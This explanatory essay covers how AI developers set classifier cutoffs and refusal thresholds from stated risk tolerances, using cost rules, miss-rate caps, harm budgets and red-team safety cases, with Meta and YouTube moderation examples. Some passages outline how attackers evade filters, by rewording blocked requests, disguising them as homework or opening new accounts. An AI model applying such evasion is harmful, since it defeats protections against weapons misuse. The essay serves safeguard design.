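# From a stated risk tolerance to a refusal threshold in AI models

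## What a risk tolerance says and what a refusal threshold does

Some requests to publicly available AI models could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network, so developers train the models to decline them and run separate automated filters over the conversation. How strict these defences should be depends on the company's risk tolerance, which is the amount of a given harm it says it is prepared to accept. Companies mostly state this tolerance in words, in policy documents. The refusal threshold is the point at which the system stops answering. Setting that threshold from a stated tolerance takes a series of estimates and judgement calls.

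A graduate student might ask GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, why the respiratory virus in her cell culture has stopped growing. The question is dual-use, meaning the answer could serve a legitimate purpose, such as vaccine research, or a harmful one, such as making a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the kinds of help OpenAI restricts. OpenAI runs her conversation through two classifiers in sequence, which are smaller automated systems that score how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. A fast one checks only whether the topic is biological, chemical or cyber risk. If it is, a slower one compares the model's answer with a list of threats and blocks the answer if it counts as high-risk.

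A filter of this kind usually has a numerical cutoff, and it acts on any score at or above that number. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a classifier gives the student's question a score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system blocks the answer if the company has set the cutoff at 0.5, but would allow it at 0.8, even though the question and the classifier are the same.

She may still get an answer if her question is blocked. As of August 2026, when someone asked Claude Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, a virology question like hers, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answered instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a fallback. The main model can also decline because of its training, without any classifier firing, and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes the two events. So a refusal threshold may be a cutoff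 that somebody set or a tendency that the model learned.

If the student asked only one blocked question, probably nothing more would happen. If she keeps trying and her account reaches a risk threshold in OpenAI's monitoring, the company may send the account to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The condition that sends a case to a stronger check is called an escalation trigger. OpenAI can then move her to stricter blocking, invite her to apply for vetted access, cut off the biology capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI concedes that acting on whole accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

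### Tolerance, appetite and capability

Risk tolerance is usually defined as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk after risk treatment" in pursuit of its objectives. The definition comes from ISO Guide 73, a 2009 vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization, and the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces it under *Risk tolerance*. In AI, the treatment includes the filters, so the tolerance concerns the harm that still gets through while they are running.

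Risk appetite is broader than risk tolerance. ZenGRC, a compliance software vendor, quotes ISO's definition of appetite as the "amount and type of risk" that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. A developer can have a large appetite for releasing new models quickly and almost no tolerance for one particular harm. Wolters Kluwer (2021) also applies tolerance to individual risks, and cites a consultant's complaint that risk programmes use the two terms inconsistently. COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance associations whose risk framework many companies follow, defines tolerance differently, as acceptable variation in performance around a business objective. ISO's sense of tolerance fits the misuse of AI better because it concerns the harm that remains rather than a missed target.

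None of these definitions contains a figure. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts the ISO wording and adds that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no established guideline exists, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The 2023 text therefore gives developers no official figure for acceptable misuse, though NIST is now revising the framework.

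What developers have instead, mostly, is capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, and reaching it obliges the developer to add protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition of the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way to reach it is for a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems, with no human intervention. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at that level. The threshold establishes that Astra needs strong filters. It does not establish how many harmful answers the filters may let through, and for that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains these levels, has only the requirement that risks be "sufficiently minimized". (OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging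 Face* (2026).)

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. They find risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend defining a risk threshold first, using it to help set the capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. But developers often skip the first step. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe capability as a proxy for risk that often leaves out circumstances such as who is likely to attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer at 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer's capability thresholds work as implicit tolerances, but terms such as "appropriate" and "acceptable"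 leave nearly everything to discretion.

### An adjective, a comparison or a number

When a company does state a risk tolerance, it most often uses an adjective or something close to one, such as "low", "acceptable" or "sufficiently minimized". People can easily agree on such a term, but it is hard to show that anyone has violated it. Two conscientious engineers could read "low" and set the cutoff at 0.3 and at 0.8, and nobody could show from the document that either was wrong.

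A risk tolerance stated as a comparison is firmer, provided the baseline stays fixed. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers use a similar idea called marginal risk, which is the difference in risk from some baseline. Anthropic, for example, asks what a model adds to what a search engine already offers. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baselines vary a lot. Some developers compare with human performance or an earlier state of the world, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model only has to be about as safe as the last one, or as a rival's, total risk can rise for years without any release failing the test.

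Older industries commonly state their risk tolerances as numbers. According to Ziosi and colleagues, failures in US aviation that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These are limits on harm, or on failures that lead directly to it.

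The clearest number from an AI developer limited a model's answers on a test rather than harm to people. In its December 2025 safety framework, xAI, which makes the Grok models, said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test (xAI, 2025). The framework left open how that rate relates to the number of people harmed. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that xAI did not specify whether the figure held with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A numerical limit can also be lenient. The same framework accepted any dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on an honesty test. The replacement framework, effective from June 2026, omits both figures and requires risks to be "acceptable" (xAI, 2026).

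### From the tolerance to the setting

Between the stated tolerance and the student's blocked question lie several decisions, and different people tend to make them.

| Step | The judgement | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated tolerance | How much of this harm is acceptable | Board and senior leadership, within the law |
| Harm scenario | Who could do what with the model's help, and how bad it would be | Threat specialists, often with outside experts |
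| Required catch rate | What share of harmful requests the system must block | Safety and policy staff, with leadership approving |
| Cutoff | Which score delivers that share on test data | Engineers |
| Refusal rate | Whether the resulting blocks are bearable for users | Product and policy managers |
| Escalation trigger | Which flagged cases deserve a stronger check, a person or the authorities | Enforcement and legal staff |

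The top row follows NIST, which has governing authorities set risk tolerance and management align the technical work with it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra's safeguards, and leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The lower rows are inferred from the skills each step takes and will differ between firms.

The harm scenario probably matters more than its place in the table suggests. California's law on frontier AI gives one measure of severity, defining a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The scenario also has to describe how the harm happens. For biological weapons, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help across many steps, so it is less concerned about one answer getting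 past one layer of defence. Its cybersecurity scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, where a single success could be enough. The same tolerance for deaths or damage can therefore require quite different catch rates in the two fields.

xAI's old criterion entered this chain at the third row. Answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries means blocking more than 95% of them, and the framework did not derive that 95% from a tolerated amount of harm. Going from a tolerated harm to a cutoff is possible, with a short formula, when the classifier's scores behave like probabilities. The refusal rate then comes out as a consequence. If users find it unbearable, somebody has to go back up the table and change an earlier answer.

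### Four outcomes and a rare harm

A filter that can only block or allow has four possible outcomes. It is correct when it blocks a harmful request or allows a harmless one. Blocking a harmless request is a false positive, or over-refusal. Allowing a harmful one is a miss, or under-refusal. The catch rate, or recall, is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful. The refusal rate is the share of all requests that the filter blocks.

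These measures can look very different for the same filter. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful (the base rate), which makes 100 harmful requests a day. Suppose also that the filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Requests per day | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
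| Allowed | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The filter correctly classifies 95% of harmful requests and 99.9% of harmless ones, but fewer than 1% of its flags are correct (95 out of 10,095). Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even a 0.1% error rate on harmless requests produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, about 49% of the same filter's flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct at the original base rate, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless request in 105,000.

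Escalation therefore needs its own trigger. At five minutes a case, reviewing 10,095 flags would take some 840 hours of human work every day, nearly all of it spent on innocent people. If a second automated check kept all the true flags and wrongly confirmed 1 in 100 of the false ones, about 195 cases would remain, roughly half of them real. OpenAI's pair of classifiers works roughly this way, and it also reviews accounts for repeated attempts, which a single wrongly flagged question would not produce.

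Moving the cutoff cannot fix the precision problem without a tradeoff. Harmful and harmless requests overlap in their scores, because a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker can ask nearly the same thing, and any cutoff within the overlap puts some requests on the wrong side. Suppose a lower cutoff in the example raises the catch rate from 95% to 99% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The filter now stops four more harmful requests a day and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what one harmful answer could lead to, which the classifier does not measure.

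Published tests show a similar exchange. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, and the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, against 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. The model and its safeguards had both changed, so this was more than a moved cutoff, but users with innocent biology questions still paid for the improvement. (The 4.7% applies to SecureBio's test requests. Across all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology, the figure could be far lower.)

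A better classifier or a better-trained model can reduce both errors because it separates harmful from harmless requests more cleanly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, on broader tests of difficult conversations, Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. For its August 2026 update to Fable 5, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and found in testing that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, while the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use requests. But the update also narrowed the model's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones, which had been wide at launch. Without a catch rate from before and after the update, an outsider cannot tell how much of the drop came from sharper classification and how much from a looser boundary.

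### Requests, sessions and users

A refusal rate also depends on whether one counts requests, sessions or users. The example filter blocks about 0.1% of requests. If a session contains 20 requests and blocks fall at random, about 2% of sessions include at least one block. Among users who have 30 such sessions in a month, for a total of 600 requests each, about 45% would have at least one request blocked. A company could truthfully publish any of these three figures for the same filter.

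Blocks are concentrated among virologists and security researchers rather than spread at random, and they rarely affect someone editing a novel. The true share of users affected is therefore likely to be well under 45%, but those users are blocked far more often than the average suggests. A per-request rate hides this concentration, and even a per-user rate leaves out how often each person is blocked.

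Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June launch announcement, reported that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued that this figure is comfortable for question and answer but less so for an eight-hour autonomous job. Rough arithmetic supports this. If a typical session had 20 requests and blocks fell at random, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. At that rate, an AI agent that made 500 requests in one long job would have about a 72% chance of at least one block. An agent doing ordinary accounting might never come near a restricted topic, but it also reads a great deal that nobody typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for two related models, says that files and web search results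 can also trigger a fallback to another model.

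## Calculating a cutoff from a tolerated level of harm

The refusal rates above follow from cutoffs that the examples assumed. A developer could instead derive a cutoff from its risk tolerance by assigning a weight to each kind of error, by capping the miss rate, or by deciding how many harmful incidents it would accept in a year. A hypothetical developer with the traffic of the earlier example receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Each method would give this developer an exact cutoff, but the developer would have to guess at least one of the inputs.

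### Pricing the two errors

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. If the filter blocks it, the block is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a wrong block. If the filter allows it, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Blocking is at least as cheap as allowing when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

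p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any choice between two classes. The version here assumes that correct decisions do no harm. If the developer thinks a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a wrong block, the cutoff is 1 in 10,000, and the filter should block even a request that is 99.99% likely to be harmless.

Banks face the same choice with credit cards. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by stopping a fraud, loses $20 by annoying an honest customer, and earns 2% on a legitimate purchase. It should therefore refuse a $100 purchase once fraud is about 15% likely, but a $1,000 purchase at about 4%, because the possible loss is larger.

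The developer can measure part of C_FP by counting the users who cancel after a block, or by timing how long a researcher needs to find the answer elsewhere. C_FN is mostly a guess. Suppose a wrong block costs $10 and the feared incident would cost $1 billion, the figure in California's law. If one harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to that incident, a miss costs $100,000 on average and the cutoff is about 1 in 10,000. If the chance is 1 in a million, a miss costs $1,000 on average and the cutoff is about 1 in 100. The developer has little data for choosing between these estimates. Koessler and colleagues also treat the acceptable ratio of misses to false alarms as a value judgement, which better data alone would not settle. They recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm is severe and irreversible.

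The rule also requires a calibrated score, meaning that about 1 in 10,000 of the requests scored 0.0001 is harmful. Many classifiers do not produce such scores. Elkan describes a common type whose probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases in the right order. The remedy is to find by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. At 1 in 10,000, experts would have to label 30,000 requests near the cutoff to find about three harmful ones.

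A score can also be calibrated for the wrong population. Suppose the developer trained its classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of harm, but only within the training set. In live traffic harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so the same score means odds of about 9 to 100,000, or roughly 1 in 11,000. This correction, which Elkan also derives, assumes that harmful and harmless requests each look the way they did in training. (Verified researchers have a different base rate again, so the score would mean something else for them.)

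The cost rule can also be used to calculate how bad a cutoff t implies a miss is relative to a wrong block. The ratio is (1 − t) / t. A cutoff of 0.25 implies that a miss is three times as bad as a wrong block, and a cutoff of 0.80 implies that a wrong block is four times as bad as a miss. Someone who learned that a company uses a cutoff of 0.80 for weapons questions might conclude that it considers wrongly blocking a student worse than helping an attacker.

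But that conclusion holds only if the score is calibrated for live traffic. If the 0.80 came from the classifier trained on equal numbers, it corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 25,000, and the cutoff implies that a miss is about 25,000 times as harmful as a wrong block. The same caution applies when a social media company such as Meta changes the score at which it removes posts, because a published cutoff is hard to interpret without an account of what the score means.

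### Capping the miss rate

Developers who would rather not put a number on the harm of a biological attack can instead set a maximum miss rate, then choose the cutoff that wrongly blocks the fewest harmless requests within that limit. This is called Neyman-Pearson classification. xAI's former limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries was a cap on the miss rate. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare classes, notes that this approach has a practical advantage over the cost rule, which gives no explicit control over how often a particular error occurs.

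Suppose the developer has 1,000 harmful test requests and wants to miss at most 5% of all harmful requests. If the developer chooses the cutoff that misses 50 of the 1,000, the true miss rate will exceed 5% about half the time, because the test sample may by luck be easier than the requests that arrive later. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, warn that the true error can be well above the limit, and they give an algorithm that leaves a margin for bad luck. It works with any classifier that produces scores. To be 95% sure of staying under 5%, the developer could miss only about 38 of the 1,000.

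Stricter caps need more test data. To show a miss rate of at most 0.5% with the same 95% confidence, the developer needs at least 598 harmful test requests, and with exactly 598 the model must catch all of them. The developer can compute the margin exactly from its test results, but it has to guess whether the test requests resemble the ones attackers will send. The method also gives no basis for choosing the 5% or 0.5% cap.

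A developer that wants to cap both errors often can't do it with a single cutoff. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses two cutoffs and leaves the cases between them undecided, which for a filter could mean sending them to a human reviewer. The error limits then apply only to the cases the system decides. If no pair of cutoffs passes the test, the algorithm leaves every case undecided. At 10 million requests a day, leaving 1% undecided would send reviewers 100,000 cases daily, so the developer could use this method only after an earlier filter.

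*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) presents a related method, which limits an average loss rather than just an error rate. The developer first defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each harmful test request. The loss could be 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, or it could reflect how useful the answer would be to an attacker. Then it picks the least strict cutoff at which

(total loss on the test set + 1) / (number of test requests + 1) ≤ the limit

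The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible result on the next request. With 1,000 test requests and a 5% limit, the developer can miss up to 49 and still guarantee that the expected loss on the next harmful request is at most 5%. This allows more misses than the 38 above because the guarantee holds on average over all the test sets the developer might have drawn, rather than for 95% of them. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average loss in the worst cases. That would suit weapons questions better, because a low average loss could include a few very damaging answers.

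The guarantee holds only if the test requests and the future requests are exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to automatic controllers, defines this as having the same joint distribution in any order. Roughly, nobody could tell from the requests alone which came before launch and which came after. This may be a reasonable assumption for X-ray images, which do not change in response to the classifier. But an attacker whose request is blocked rewords it and tries again, so the requests that arrive after launch depend on the cutoff.

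Suppose all 49 missed test requests were disguised as homework questions. Once someone posts that trick online, most harmful requests may use it, and the true miss rate could approach 100% while the calculation still gives 5%. The developer should recalibrate with newer attacks, but each new guarantee only covers attacks like the ones already collected.

### Starting from a harm budget

A harm budget starts from the attacker, because even a valid guarantee for the next request does not limit what a persistent attacker can do with a hundred requests. Suppose the developer estimates that its model, with no safeguards, would add 0.1 serious incidents a year, or one every ten years, and the developer will tolerate 0.01 a year. If every malicious user is equally dangerous, the safeguards must stop 90% of them. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards inherent risk and the risk after them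 residual risk, a distinction that Ziosi and colleagues apply to AI.

To stop 90% of malicious users, a filter may need to catch more than 90% of their requests. Suppose one harmful answer is enough and each malicious user can try 20 times, with an independent chance of being caught each time. The filter stops a user only if it catches all 20 attempts. If r is the catch rate per request, r²⁰ must be at least 0.9, so r must be at least about 99.5%. If users lose all access the first time they are caught, only their first request matters, so a catch rate of 90% is enough.

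| The attacker's situation | Catch rate needed per request |
|---|---|
| Needs one answer, can try 20 times | about 99.5% |
| Needs one answer, loses all access at the first catch | 90% |
| Needs one answer, loses an account at each catch, has five accounts | about 97.9% |
| Needs ten answers, loses all access at the first catch | about 21% |

Opening new accounts undoes most of the benefit of a ban. With a 90% catch rate and five accounts, a malicious user has a 41% chance of getting an answer, and the expected harm rises to 0.041 incidents a year, about four times the tolerated level. With 20 accounts, the user again has 20 attempts and an 88% chance of success. Banning users at the first catch is also unrealistic for a rare harm, because in the earlier example it would ban up to 10,000 innocent users a day.

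The result depends heavily on the harm scenario. In the last row of the table, an attack takes ten separate answers and getting caught once ends it, so even a poor filter stops most attackers. OpenAI assumes something close to this for biological weapons, although it does not ban people the first time they are caught. The first row is the better guide for an exploit that spreads by itself.

The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. If a classifier always gives the same sentence the same score, sending it 20 times is no better than sending it once. But an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts.

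The developer chose the 0.01 and can measure r on test requests, but it guessed the 0.1 and the 20. If the model would add one incident a year without safeguards, rather than 0.1, the filter must stop 99% of malicious users, which requires catching 99.95% of their requests. If the true figure is 0.02, the filter must stop only half of them, and catching 96.6% of their requests is enough. Once the developer knows the required catch rate, it can find the cutoff by the Neyman-Pearson method. The number of wrong blocks then depends on the classifier. In the earlier example, a 99% catch rate meant about 50,000 wrong blocks a day, and 99.5% would mean more.

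A real developer also has to divide its budget between harms. If it tolerates 0.01 incidents a year in total, that total has to cover both biology and cybersecurity. Koessler and colleagues give a precedent from US rocket launches. Regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, about the same total.

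Counting expected incidents also treats one enormous disaster like many small ones, whereas some regulators deliberately treat the single large disaster as worse. For example, the Dutch limit on the probability of a nuclear accident becomes a hundred times stricter when the number of deaths is ten times larger. A developer that shared this aversion to large disasters would need a smaller risk budget for a pandemic than expected deaths alone would suggest.

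### Measuring the attacker's effort

A better calculation would replace the guess of 20 attempts with something the developer can test. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, propose measuring how long it takes to get around the safeguards. They use this measurement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Google DeepMind also plans to use safety cases to show that misuse risk is "tolerably low", according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

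The goal is to show that the protected model adds no more than some expected amount of harm, T. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents a path to that harm. A red team, people paid to break the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). The results give each tester a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

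Clymer and colleagues deal with repeat accounts by testing bans separately. The developer tells the main red team when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score, but does not ban them, because that would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks.

An "uplift model" turns these hours into expected harm. Its basic form is:

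risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The developer averages the chance of success over how long people persist, because someone who works for six months is more likely to succeed than someone who gives up after three weeks. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model available and again with no model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, and 1% would succeed without the model and 2% with an unprotected one. The unprotected model then adds 0.1 incidents a year, as in the harm budget above. For the protected model to add no more than 0.01 incidents a year, the safeguards must hold the average chance of success to 1.1%.

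Safeguards lower that average by slowing attackers down. Say a novice can use five answers a day and needs 100, which takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting around the safeguards for those 100 answers takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. Many people will have given up by then. The developer has measured the evasion time, but experts estimated the number of attempts, the damage and how persistent attackers are.

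The developer has to find the cutoff by trial and error: pick one, run the red team, estimate the risk, and tighten the filter if the risk is above T. It also has to keep testing after launch, because the public may find a jailbreak that the red team missed. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer can fix the problem or restrict access within a month. That is fast enough in their simulation, where a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard takes three months to push the risk above T.

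That result depends on attacks being slow. It also assumes that publishing the jailbreak does not attract more attempts, which seems optimistic. The paper defines an attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000, and does not resolve how to handle harms that take only a few requests. It calls the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". I would trust the testing procedure more than any number from the model.

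### Risk models with real figures

A calculation for one model soon goes out of date, because the next model is usually more capable. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a way to update it in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, pairs two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the protection, such as the number of jailbroken conversations per month. Given any two of the risk tolerance, the level of danger and the level of protection, a risk model determines the third, so a developer who has fixed the first two can calculate the minimum protection required.

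In the harm-budget example, suppose a new model would add 0.2 incidents a year without safeguards, rather than 0.1. To stay at 0.01, the developer must now stop 95% of malicious users instead of 90%. If each user makes 20 attempts, the filter must catch about 99.7% of attempts, up from 99.5%. If the developer keeps the same filter and still stops only 90% of malicious users, it is accepting twice as much harm, even if its written policy hasn't changed. Campos and colleagues would have the developer pause development until the protection is strong enough.

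In their fictional worked example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, would need a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Justifying the link between those figures is the difficult part. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for doing so, from defining scenarios and estimating the harm without AI to adding up the extra harm with it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies such modelling to cyberattacks, using estimates from both human experts and language models, but a human panel estimated uplift for only one of its nine scenarios.

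In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) took the method as far as calculating a required level of protection. For each type of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They based their capability estimate on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 trials. They estimated that unrestricted public access to a model at that level would add $67.9 billion of harm a year.

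If society tolerated $1 billion, access controls and other safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would give. In other words, they would have to remove 98.5% of the added harm. This is the same division as 0.01 by 0.1, but with dollars in place of incidents. (The $1 billion is California's figure for a single incident, not a year's total, so Anterola and colleagues use it only as a rough reference.)

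Most of the inputs are the authors' own estimates, and the $500 billion has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm scales with that figure, so the required reduction ranges from about 93% to 99%. The calculation also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, where defensive AI may help most. If defenders neutralised all of that and the true cost of cybercrime were $100 billion, the required reduction would be about 73%. I find the general conclusion, that an AI model like this needs strong restrictions, much easier to accept than the figure of 98.5%.

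Anterola and colleagues declined to give a number for biology, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check the estimates against outcomes. An attack also has to pass through several stages, including obtaining the material, preparing it and releasing it. If a model makes planning easy but the laboratory work remains very hard, the chance of success may hardly change. But an attacker who can't get the material one way may be able to get it another way, and AI tools are starting to help with laboratory work too. A developer could get almost any required catch rate by changing its assumptions about these stages.

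### Are the inputs too uncertain?

Many people would conclude from these ranges that the whole exercise is false precision. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a company that must stay below a number has a reason to produce low estimates, and that the uncertainty makes this easy. Having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack would partly address this, because no one assessor would control the total. Regulators could also check the estimates.

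The usual reply is that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, so refusing to calculate the level only hides it. Campos and colleagues argue that developers set a tolerance implicitly through the protections they choose, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that this makes the tolerance hard for outsiders to examine. I think this is right, but those choices alone may not reveal what the tolerance is. A cutoff of 0.80 implies a definite cost ratio only if we know what the score means. A 99.5% catch rate fits a low tolerance if attackers are persistent, or an even lower one if they try only a few times. The argument also doesn't show that a calculated number is better than an experienced person's judgement.

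Calculating a cutoff is easier to justify when the conclusion holds across a wide range of guesses. In the harm-budget example, if attackers had 20 independent tries, the required catch rate stayed above 96% for any estimate of unprotected harm from 0.02 to 1 incident a year, a fiftyfold range. A filter that caught 80% would fall short throughout that range. But the required rate dropped to 21% if the attack needed ten answers. The developer in this example would therefore learn more from studying how attacks work than from refining its estimate of yearly incidents.

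GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no accepted way to judge whether safeguards against biological weapons work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. A developer could follow that advice by calculating a range of cutoffs, choosing within it by judgement, and recording which guesses it relied on.

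## Social media platforms that moved their removal thresholds

Social media companies have moved cutoffs on systems that handle billions of posts, and some of the results are public. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered several of its cutoffs in October 2023 and raised many of them in January 2025. In spring 2020, YouTube let its classifiers remove videos that a person would normally have checked first. Both companies were fairly open about which kind of error they preferred to make, but it is harder to work out how many errors they made after these changes.

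### Meta in October 2023

Meta's classifiers can automatically hide or remove a post or comment if its score reaches a cutoff. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, comments on Instagram rose five- to tenfold in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, and violent content also increased. Meta lowered its cutoff for hiding hostile comments in the region from 80% certainty to 40%. That seemed to work in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent content continued to come from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the cutoff there to 25%. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* takes this account from the Wall Street Journal.

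The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) gives the same 80% and 25%, also from the Journal, so the figures rest on one newspaper's reporting. Meta confirmed to US senator Elizabeth Warren in January 2024 that it had lowered the confidence level at which it acts automatically. According to the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024), Meta did not acknowledge a lower cutoff for the Palestinian territories. But a spokesperson had already told the Journal that Meta needed a lower cutoff there to match the results in other regions, because more comments from Palestinians broke the rules.

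That reason makes sense if the goal is for users everywhere to see about the same number of hostile comments. But it means a Palestinian's comment could be hidden at a score that would leave an Egyptian's comment up. Under the cost rule, the move from 80% to 25% implies that Meta had come to treat missing a hostile comment as a worse error than wrongly hiding a comment, but only if the scores are calibrated.

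Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that Meta hired to review its conduct during fighting in May 2021, found that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. BSR also found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. In October 2023, Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on Instagram comments, because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly. The choice between an 80% and a 25% removal threshold therefore had no effect on those comments.

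Meta's staff disagreed about the change. Ynetnews describes a dispute between the company's teams in Tel Aviv and Dubai, and one employee wrote on an internal forum that Meta's statements and actions seemed "completely opposed".

The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, looked at the wider change that December. *Al-Shifa Hospital* reports that Meta had also lowered the cutoff for automatically removing violent and graphic content. *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* reports that Meta did the same for hate speech, incitement and bullying. Meta told the Board that these measures applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, and that it had put safety first during an exceptional surge of violent material. The Board noted that the measures made Meta more likely to remove posts that broke no rule.

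One such post was a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. An Instagram user posted it in the second week of November, and a classifier removed it. The user appealed, and the system rejected the appeal without human review because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. After the Board picked the case, Meta could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which would have justified removal, so it restored the video behind a warning screen.

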